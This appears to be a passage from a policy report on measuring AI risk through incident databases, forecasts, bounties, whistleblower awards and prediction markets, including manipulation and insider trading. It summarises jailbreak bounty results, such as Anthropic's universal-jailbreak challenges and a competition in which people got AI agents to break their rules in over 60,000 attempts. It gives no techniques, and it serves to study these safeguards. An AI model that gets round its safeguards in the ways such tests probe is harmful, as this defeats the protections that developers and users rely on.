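Users of both databases have thousands of entries to sort, so they increasingly rely on language models. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models' classifications of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database with answers agreed on by two expert reviewers. The reviewers first classified each incident independently by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU AI Act.

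The experts often disagreed before their discussion. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Several models matched or beat this standard on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human standard on everything.

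The researchers tested the model on the same ten incidents they had used to revise the instructions, so the final result probably overstates how well the model performs. With so few incidents, one changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. The researchers plan a larger study with separate test cases.

The test also left out the two decisions that matter most for a count, which are whether an event qualifies as an incident and whether two reports describe the same one. Editors had already accepted all ten incidents and grouped the reports on each. Better models may make these decisions well, but they can't settle cases that the definition leaves open. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds are inherently ambiguous.

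### Forecasting the count

Participants in an AI forecasting hackathon built a statistical model that projected 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year in the AI Incident Database by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a change in the growth rate around 2021 and extra weight on recent years. They tested the model by using earlier data to predict the counts for 2022 to 2024. It didn't always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

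A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. The count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so the projection in effect extends the recent trend. Starting from 362 incidents in 2025, it implies about 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030. Editors would have to add 42 to 77 a week, up from seven in 2025. If they can't, the forecast will be too high regardless of how much harm AI does.

Abraham and colleagues made a narrower forecast, covering self-driving incidents from March 2025 to February 2026. Their model predicted 0.8 a month, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. A negative number of incidents is impossible, and the rest of the range covers most monthly counts from the previous decade, so an official would have learned very little from the forecast.

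A prediction market or tournament might do better than these models, but it would be forecasting the same thing. Suppose traders were betting on whether the AI Incident Database would list more than 500 incidents for 2027. They would need to know how many editors will be working, whether a prolific contributor is about to stop, and how editors plan to group related events. They would also need to know when the market's organiser will check the total, because editors keep adding incidents to past years. The rules can also change, and Atherton and McGregor published a new version of the editors' guide in October 2026.

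Bettors could also change the result by submitting incidents. If the total stood at 495 shortly before the market closed, someone who had bet on "yes" could find and submit six real but obscure incidents, because so many never reach the database. The extra entries would make the database more complete, but an official might mistake them for a rise in harm. The OECD's total is harder for an outsider to change, but the OECD replaced its method in November 2024 and could do so again while a market was open.

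California's collision reports would be a better basis for a market. A question about collisions per million autonomous miles is clearly defined, adjusts for growth in use, and doesn't depend on what journalists choose to cover. It covers only one kind of AI incident, but officials could ask similar questions wherever the law requires companies to report both harm and usage.

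## The record of bounties for flaws, test questions and tips

Sponsors can use bounties to obtain facts that would otherwise stay secret, because a bounty only requires someone who can check the submissions. A market on AI incidents, by contrast, can't pay out until someone publishes a total. Sponsors have offered money for flaws in AI systems, exam questions that AI can't answer, the solution to an old cryptography puzzle, and tips about fraud.

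### What a prize pays for

Suppose a regulator offers $20,000 for the first authentic document showing a model's training compute, and five equally able people look for it. If one of them is sure to succeed, each has a one-in-five chance, so entering is worth $4,000 to each. At $100 an hour, that covers 40 hours of work, so anyone who expects to need 60 hours will stay out.

Usually nobody is sure to succeed. If each of the five has a 30% chance of finding the document, there is a 17% chance that they all fail. The prize is then worth about $3,300 to each entrant, which pays for 33 hours of work. Entrants also have to guess how many rivals they have. If there are 50 equally able entrants and one of them is sure to win, the prize is worth $400 to each, which pays for four hours. A sponsor who advertises widely may therefore get many shallow searches when the job needs a few deep ones. Inviting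 a handful of people avoids this, but the sponsor then has to know whom to invite.

In return, the regulator pays no prize if nobody succeeds, and doesn't have to know which method will work. An analyst hired for 200 hours at the same rate would cost $20,000 whether or not they succeeded.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Twelve valid reports of different flaws prove that a system has at least 12 flaws, but they don't show how many remain to be found. If nobody reports anything, the system may be sound, or the prize may have been too small to make anyone look hard.

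Repeat reports help estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. That chance is roughly the share of reports that describe a flaw seen only once. Suppose a programme receives 100 valid reports describing 40 different flaws. Twenty flaws appear once, ten appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 60 reports. Here, the chance is about 20%. I. J. Good, who also devised the logarithmic scoring rule, published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

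The statistician Anne Chao later derived a minimum for the number of flaws still unseen:

unseen ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of flaws reported once and f₂ is the number reported twice. In the example, the minimum is 20² / (2 × 10) = 20, so the system probably has at least 60 flaws. If four flaws had been reported once and 20 twice, the minimum would be 0.4, and the search would look nearly complete for flaws of the kind these people can find.

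Most bounties make this calculation unreliable by paying only the first person to report a flaw. Someone who suspects that a flaw is already known has no reason to report it. If half of the flaws seen twice were reported only once for this reason, f₁ would rise to 25, f₂ would fall to 5, and the estimate of unseen flaws would rise from 20 to about 63. A sponsor could pay a small fee for duplicate reports that arrive before it publishes the flaw, although friends might then share a finding and each collect the fee.

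### Flaws in AI systems

In 2021 Twitter held an early bounty for finding algorithmic bias. It released the software that had chosen how to crop users' photographs and offered five prizes worth $7,000 in total, the largest being $3,500. Bogdan Kulynych won first place by showing that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. At $100 an hour, the prize pool would have paid for 70 hours of work. The winning entry established that the bias existed, but Twitter would have needed a random sample of users' photographs to learn how many users it had affected.

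AI developers now offer more money, much of it for "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that get a model to answer a whole set of prohibited questions. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a technique that worked on all ten test questions.

That result is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because if each of the 183 had an independent 1% chance of success, there would still have been a 16% chance that they all failed. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for about a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, an average of about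 $15 per hour worked, but nearly all participants earned nothing.

Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable here because a published jailbreak could help someone do harm, but it means officials learn only what the company chooses to share. A regulator could leave out the techniques and ask for the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes, which would be more useful than the amount paid out.

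In 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK's AI Security Institute that counted failed attempts as well as successes. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded, a little over 3%. The prize pool was about $172,000, or less than $3 per success. But people repeat whatever works and abandon whatever doesn't, so 3% doesn't measure how often agents misbehave for ordinary users.

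Google started a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. The programme pays for security flaws but sensibly excludes jailbreaks and objectionable output. Google wants users to report those through the product, since it needs many reports to see how common a problem is.

### Exam questions that had to defeat the models

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI used a bounty to buy questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge they released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Writers whose questions were good enough could also become co-authors of the paper.

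Every question first went to several leading AI models, and only questions that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. The final exam has 2,500 questions, so reviewers and later checks removed about four in five of those that had passed.

The prizes cost $200 per final question, which is cheap for expert work, but at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions earned their writers no money. The pool comes to about $7 per attempt, or four minutes of work at $100 an hour. Co-authorship must have been much of the incentive, and a regulator that wants private test questions may have nothing similar to offer.

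The filter also favored questions with wrong reference answers, because a model "fails" a question whenever its answer differs from the writer's, even if the writer is wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models disagreed with every one. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This can happen without cheating, since an honest writer who makes a mistake sees the models fail and concludes that the question is hard.

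The reviewers were poorly placed to catch such mistakes, because the organisers didn't expect them to verify a full solution if it would take more than about five minutes. After the release, the organisers ran a second bounty, for faulty questions, and removed some before they fixed the final set in April 2025. Later audits still found many errors:

- In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions without images. When the exam's organisers had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.
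- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

The physics figure may not hold for the rest of the exam. The reviewers started with 228 questions in physics and related fields and dropped those that didn't require an exact answer or several steps of reasoning, which left 99. Some of the 99 had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles, and the reference answer uses 10 million. One million is an equally standard choice, but a model that uses it is marked wrong.

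Errors like these matter most when models become good. If 16% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 84%, and an official might think it still has something to learn. Another model could get a higher score by reproducing the writers' mistakes.

A second expert could check each question by solving it without seeing the answer. At three hours per question and $100 an hour, this would cost $750,000 for 2,500 questions, more than the original prize pool. It would be cheaper to recheck only the questions on which several strong models give the same answer and that answer differs from the reference. The sponsor could also hold back half of each prize until the question had been used for a year without anyone finding a flaw, which would give writers a reason to check their own work.

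### Errors in FrontierMath

More careful vetting doesn't guarantee better answers. FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics whose scores forecasters have tried to predict, consists of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. The log of changes supports that figure:

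| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

A correction may have fixed a problem's wording rather than its answer. Still, the scores that settled forecasts for the end of 2025 came from the uncorrected version.

High rewards don't seem to solve the problem either. At a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model failed to solve, according to Scientific American. That is 15 times the smaller prize in Humanity's Last Exam, but both reward a mismatch between the model's answer and the writer's.

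Critics have also objected to OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI holds out to test whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously worse on them. This is a good safeguard, but the holdout set is small. A model that truly solves 60% of problems would typically score anywhere from 46% to 74% on 50 of them, so only a large gap would be convincing. A regulator that pays for test questions should own them.

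### The origin of five numbers

Checking was much easier in a bounty that ended in October 2026. Much of the internet's encryption relies on a set of mathematical objects called elliptic curves, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve was derived from a seed, an arbitrary-looking number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explaining where it came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness.

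In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain five of the NIST elliptic curve seeds. The prize would triple to $36,864 if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he repeated the rumour that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by running English sentences through a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled number. Solinas had died earlier that year. According to one recollection quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the text was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

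People who believed that the seeds came from sentences had to guess the wording, and nobody managed it in three years. An Anthropic model then found in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998, and not from sentences. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that ten people at Anthropic claimed the bounty on 15 October. One of them, Amir Omidi, had also helped to fund it. Robinson (2026) confirms in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that they gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group.

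Valsorda checked the answer by writing a program that followed the same steps. A match with the published seeds would confirm the answer, because each seed is 20 bytes long and a chance match is practically impossible. The method generates about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency left out the rest.

A sponsor who had hired password-cracking experts would have paid them for three years to look for sentences that didn't exist. The bounty cost nothing until somebody tried a different idea. Valsorda's flexibility also helped. The announcement had asked people to crack five hashes, and strictly speaking nobody did, so an official bound by the wording of a public notice might have had to refuse payment.

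Few of the numbers overseers want can be checked this way. No short program can confirm a claim that a model used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example. The regulator has to decide whether the document behind the claim is authentic, and it will often need the developer's records to do so.

### Awards to informants

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the most experience of paying for inside information. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10–30% of what it collects. The money comes from a fund financed by violators' penalties. By the autumn of 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

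The table combines that report with the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and a law firm's summary of the latest results, Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

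A few large cases explain much of the variation. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million.

The averages make informing look more profitable than it is. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made 48 awards and issued final denials to 275 people, so about 15% of these claims succeeded. Most tips never lead to a claim. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, and about 12,000 of them came from two people. The year's awards come to $4,000 for each of the other 15,000 tips. This comparison is rough because awards usually come years after the tip, but an engineer who could lose a well-paid job would want much better odds.

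An informant can also do everything right and receive nothing. One person in 2025 explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped draft subpoenas, but the SEC paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, published by an advocacy site, criticizes the agency for rejecting all 24 claims it decided in those three months. The 65 awards made by the end of the fiscal year suggest that this was a bad quarter and not a change of policy, though Smoak still considers the agency stingier than it used to be.

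The awards also don't pay for numbers alone. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP isn't itself illegal, so an employee who revealed the figure would get nothing under a scheme like the SEC's unless the developer had, for example, lied to a regulator about it and paid a large fine. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't reward them. To learn a model's training compute, a regulator would need to pay a fixed sum for authentic evidence, whether or not the evidence revealed a violation.

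Outsiders can also qualify for SEC awards, because the SEC accepts information that comes from a person's "independent analysis". Someone who works out the truth from public material may therefore have a claim. This makes such an award program more useful for AI oversight, where some of the best evidence comes from people who study chips, satellite photographs and company filings.

### Tips about smuggled chips

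Congress is considering a similar scheme for AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report violations of US export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces them. According to the *Issue Brief* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on the bill as introduced, informants would get 10–30% of fines over $1 million. They could be foreigners and could stay anonymous, and BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

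A single award could be far larger than all the awards in a typical year combined. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from the manufacturer TSMC, and the violation was discovered only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. IAPS calculates that if TSMC had been fined $1 billion, whoever discovered the violation could have received $300 million. The median annual total of export penalties since 2011 has been $29 million, so awards in a typical year would have come to between $3 million and $9 million, even if every penalty had resulted from a tip.

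The House version left committee on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed its version unanimously on 20 May, and Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* says it then went to the House. No House vote had been reported by early December. The bill's supporters replaced its whole text on the day of the Senate vote (Congressional Record on congress.wiki, 2026), so some of the terms IAPS describes may have changed.

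The table sets the main objections to paying informants beside the safeguards that IAPS describes or recommends.

| Objection | Safeguard | How well it might work |
|---|---|---|
| People will send false or frivolous reports | SEC informants swear that their information is true, and the SEC can ban people who abuse the programme | Partly: two people sent over 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025 |
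| Employees will bypass their own company | The SEC can pay more to people who reported internally first | Well: in 2021, three-quarters of the SEC's informants had tried internal channels |
| People will stage violations and report them | Awards come only from penalties that the wrongdoer has paid | Fairly well, because staging a violation exposes somebody to a larger fine |
| BIS will chase fines to fund itself | Spend the fund only on awards and on running the programme | Well, if the final law includes this limit |
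| BIS has too few staff to follow up tips | A 23% budget increase, plus some money from penalties | Uncertain, because tips may grow faster than staff |
| Small foreign resellers can't or won't pay fines | Pursue larger companies with business in the US | Poorly for tips about the resellers themselves, since no fine means no award |

The SEC's ban applies to people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and the SEC barred five people in fiscal 2025. It doesn't stop someone who sends thousands of tips but never claims an award. Software companies have also had trouble with low-quality reports, and some have closed their bounties because of it.

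IAPS thinks the rewards would improve the quality of leads as well as the number, because insiders can supply documents and context. Some evidence suggests that people will come forward even without a reward. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip.

A tip like that gives someone estimating training compute one of the hardest inputs to obtain, the number of chips. If an informant proved that a Chinese developer had received 10,000 Nvidia H100s, an analyst could calculate that three months of training at 40% utilisation would come to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The analyst would still have to find out whether the developer had other chips, and whether it had used these for one model or several.

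## Evidence on manipulation and insider trading

Markets give insiders another way to profit from what they know, and an anonymous bet is easier to hide than a claim for a bounty. People without inside information can also abuse a market by moving its price, changing the event it is about, or influencing whoever settles it. The table gives an AI example of each act.

| Act | AI example | Documented? |
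|---|---|---|
| Moving a price to mislead its readers | A developer bets that its own model used less than 10^26 FLOP, so that officials will investigate someone else | No, hypothetical |
| Changing the outcome | An engineer who has bet against a March release finds a reason to postpone it | No, hypothetical |
| Influencing the resolver | A bettor arranges extra votes for a model on the leaderboard that settles the market | No, hypothetical, though researchers have simulated it |
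| Trading on inside knowledge | An OpenAI employee uses confidential information to bet | Yes, OpenAI fired the employee |

### Laboratory tests of price manipulation

In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which some traders earned a bonus for pushing up the price of an asset. These traders bid higher, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

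*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested whether manipulators could fool people who only read the prices. Outsiders forecast the value of each asset from its price. Some traders had a stake in these forecasts and tried to mislead the outsiders, but there was no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

Manipulators may even make prices more accurate. Someone who pushes a price away from the truth lets better-informed traders profit by trading against them, which gives more people a reason to become informed. In the model in Hanson and Oprea (2009), *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, traders correct for the manipulation they expect, so that part has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part raises informed traders' profits, which can make prices more accurate on average.

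In the earlier example of a subsidised market on 10^26 FLOP, the analyst expected to make $964 from research that was right 80% of the time. If the developer first pushes the price from 50% down to 30%, an analyst whose research points to "yes" expects to make $2,671. The developer loses $2,554 if its model was above the threshold.

But some of the developer's money can go to people who do no research. Anyone who recognises the push as manipulation can move the price back to 50% and expect to make $436. Once the price is back at 50%, research is worth no more than it was before the push. The developer therefore pays for extra research only if traders can't tell whether the push came from an informed trader.

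The argument also depends on informed traders being free to trade, but most people who know a model's training compute are not. A loss of $2,554 would also deter few developers, because the maximum EU fine for a company with $500 million in revenue would be $15 million. If the true figure never becomes public and the sponsor cancels all trades, the developer loses no money by manipulating the market.

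### A field experiment on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) provides the best evidence that manipulation can last. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 yes/no markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, where users could at the time convert play money into charitable donations. They chose the direction of their bets at random. On average, they bought "yes" in a third of the markets until the price rose five percentage points, bought "no" in another third until it fell five points, and left the rest alone.

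This created a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have disappeared.

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the bets must have cost very little, because the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money (then worth $2) to move by five points.

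Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence by supposing that traders learn from prices. Someone who privately thinks an event has a 50% chance sees a price of 55%, guesses that another trader knows something, and moves their estimate towards 55%. In the simulations, traders who formed their beliefs entirely from the price never corrected it. By contrast, in a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors have usually seen many similar races and have their own idea of what the odds should be.

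Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the price push within a week, compared with 17% for markets with fewer. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, probably because traders could check the price against another forecast. The Metaculus difference could be due to chance, and the markets with more traders may have differed in other ways too.

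The researchers later repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. This time they moved prices by four points, at an average cost of about $16. Other traders again corrected part of the change, but prices in the raised markets stayed higher on average than in the lowered ones throughout the week or so that the researchers tracked them.

These results don't show that someone could keep a price far from the truth. A five-point move is small enough to look like a reaction to ordinary news, and a 40-point jump might attract more scrutiny. But a small move is enough to change an official's decision if the official follows a rule such as "investigate any model with at least a 50% chance of being above the threshold". A developer could then avoid an investigation by moving the price from 52% to 47%.

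Thin technical markets have most of the features that made the effects of manipulation persist. The Manifold market on GPT-5's training compute had 17 traders, whereas the average market in the experiment had 27. Most people have no firm opinion about an undisclosed model, so they have good reason to treat the price as evidence. The laboratory results are less relevant to these markets because experimenters gave the traders useful private information and let them all trade on it.

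### Suspicion and fake volume

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody attempts to manipulate the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers used market prices to help choose policies. When managers suspected manipulation, they trusted accurate prices too little and chose worse policies.

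An informed bet can look just like a manipulative one, so suspicion is hard to avoid. Before the 2024 US election, a French trader who had commissioned private polls and thought the price of a Donald Trump win was too low bet tens of millions of dollars on him through several Polymarket accounts. Many observers suspected an attempt to influence the race.

Trading volume can't settle such doubts, because some of it is fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Columbia University researchers looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with each other. They estimated that wash trades made up 25% of all trading over three years, Fortune (2025) reports. The share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024 and fell sharply after April 2025. An earlier analysis by the firm Chaos Labs, described by Fortune (2024), put the share at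 about a third in Polymarket's presidential election market.

Both are estimates, because some legitimate automated trading looks similar. The Columbia researchers don't suggest that Polymarket did the wash trading itself. One likely motive was to receive a new token, since crypto companies sometimes give these to their most active users and Polymarket had reportedly considered issuing one.

Wash trades can make a thin market look deep even if they don't move the price. An official who sees $1 million of trading on an AI question might conclude that many people have checked the price, when a few accounts may have passed the same money back and forth. The number of independent traders, or the cost of moving the price by five points, would be a better guide than trading volume.

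### Events that a few people control

The law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) notes that contracts on events controlled by one or a few people are especially easy to manipulate. Many AI questions concern such events. A few managers can decide when to release a model, whether to publish a benchmark score, and whether to disclose training compute. Someone who has bet on the number of AI incidents in a database may be able to change that number by submitting reports.

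Some people who can influence an outcome do bet on it. Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. US prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, of betting on Polymarket about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, which he helped plan and carry out. He has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has accused him of changing the raid to win a bet, but the case shows that people may bet on dangerous events they take part in.

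### Disputed settlements

Bettors who can't change an event may still change the official answer. Polymarket settles many markets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and others can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. They can vote on markets where they have money at stake.

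In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Voters resolved it as "yes", although the countries had not signed a deal. One voter reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to give refunds.

A few months later, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called it a suit, but the token holders voted "no". The market's wording may have been as much to blame as the token holders. "Serious incident" is much vaguer than "suit", so a market on AI incidents could easily lead to a similar dispute.

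People who later look up a market's result may not realise that anyone disputed it. For *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) observed Polymarket for four months and interviewed 27 people as they used the site. They argue that the site hides the influence of large traders, leaves much of the arguing over results to outside forums such as Discord, and then presents the outcome as settled fact. The participants came through the researchers' networks and many were new to cryptocurrency, so the study is better evidence of how people interpret the site than of how often disputes occur.

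### Rigging a leaderboard

Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets depend on the Arena leaderboard, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In January 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in an offline simulation that about 1,000 dishonest votes could change a model's ranking. A team led by Rui Min found that a few hundred could be enough. Huang's team worked with the site's operators on defences. Both results predate the newer defences, so rigging may be harder now.

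Developers can also improve their rankings without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score, luck inflates the result. For example, if 27 versions are equally good but chance typically moves each score by ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

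Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation, and it ranked second when it first appeared on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public later ranked about 30 places lower. Meta presumably wanted publicity rather than gambling profits, but the first ranking would have misled anyone who used it to settle a bet or to judge what the public model could do. A market that pays out based on leaderboard rankings gives people another reason to submit a version that differs from the public one.

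### Insiders at AI companies

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company says its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

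Other people may have done the same. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) cites Wired's report that 13 newly created accounts bet more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a count of 77 suspicious positions held by 60 accounts around OpenAI events. New accounts that bet heavily and win are suspicious, but some could belong to outsiders who guessed well, and one person can own many accounts.

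The largest known insider trading case at an AI developer concerns bets on Google's list of the year's top searches and is unrelated to AI models. On 27 May, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan, they allege that he used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on the list and made about $1.2 million.

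Polymarket's traders had given the singer d4vd almost no chance of becoming the most-searched person, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Google put Spagnuolo, the engineer, on leave and said that he had used a tool available to all its employees. If so, thousands of people could have made the same bets, and an organiser who assumes that only a few engineers know a company's secrets would underestimate the number of potential insider traders.

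Exchanges have become stricter. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it opened more than that in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). One involved a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and had traded about $4,000 with near-perfect success. The editor was fired, according to Pollard's *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* (2026). Polymarket says it flagged Spagnuolo's account and cooperated with the authorities.

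### What US law covers

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, says existing law already bans insider trading on prediction markets. It relies on Rule 180.1, a 2011 anti-fraud rule modelled on the equivalent rule for shares. In February 2026 it issued an advisory about two Kalshi cases, and in May it sued Spagnuolo on the same day as the criminal charges.

The cases so far have depended on whether a trader took confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, according to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026). An engineer who bets on an employer's secret training compute fits this description well. A developer that bets on its own training compute probably doesn't, because the secret is its own, so prosecutors might have to show instead that the developer was trying to manipulate the price.

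The courts haven't settled how far the law reaches. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked a judge to dismiss the case (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). They argue that his bets weren't financial contracts under US law, that he was an Italian in Switzerland using a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

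The argument about commercial value has worked before. In July 2025, an appeals court threw out the wire fraud conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, an online art marketplace, partly because the information he used wasn't valuable enough to the company. The law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) points out that commodities fraud doesn't require proof of commercial value, but the contracts must fall under the CFTC's authority. Sidley thinks that is harder to show for contracts on a list of popular searches than for contracts on the capture of a president, which could move oil prices. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to show that information about a frontier model's training compute has commercial value, since competitors could learn from it.

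The CFTC proposed new rules for prediction markets on 12 June, but the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) says they mainly concern which contracts exchanges may list. The law firm Cahill (2026) notes that they have no legal force unless the CFTC adopts a final version. For now, an organiser who wants to keep AI company staff out of a market has to rely on the exchange's rules, the companies' own policies and a fraud rule whose scope is disputed.

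### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Insiders know things that nobody else can find out. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short online post, argues that markets could reveal what AI company staff know and keep policymakers informed about what is happening inside the labs. It suggests subsidising the most important markets. It also warns that markets could leak dangerous information, and that people may behave worse if they expect leaks.

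The benefit of insider trading depends on what the insider reveals. Google was going to publish its search list anyway, so Spagnuolo's alleged trades could only have made the price accurate a few weeks sooner. A warning that a developer is about to release a dangerous model might be far more useful to an official. But observers see only a price, and can't tell whether an engineer or a bettor with a hunch moved it.

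Markets also attract insiders least where their knowledge would be most useful. An engineer who knows the training compute of a secret model makes money only if the figure comes out before the market closes. If that is unlikely, the engineer has little reason to risk a job and a criminal charge. A bounty for an authentic document can pay the engineer even if the figure never becomes public.

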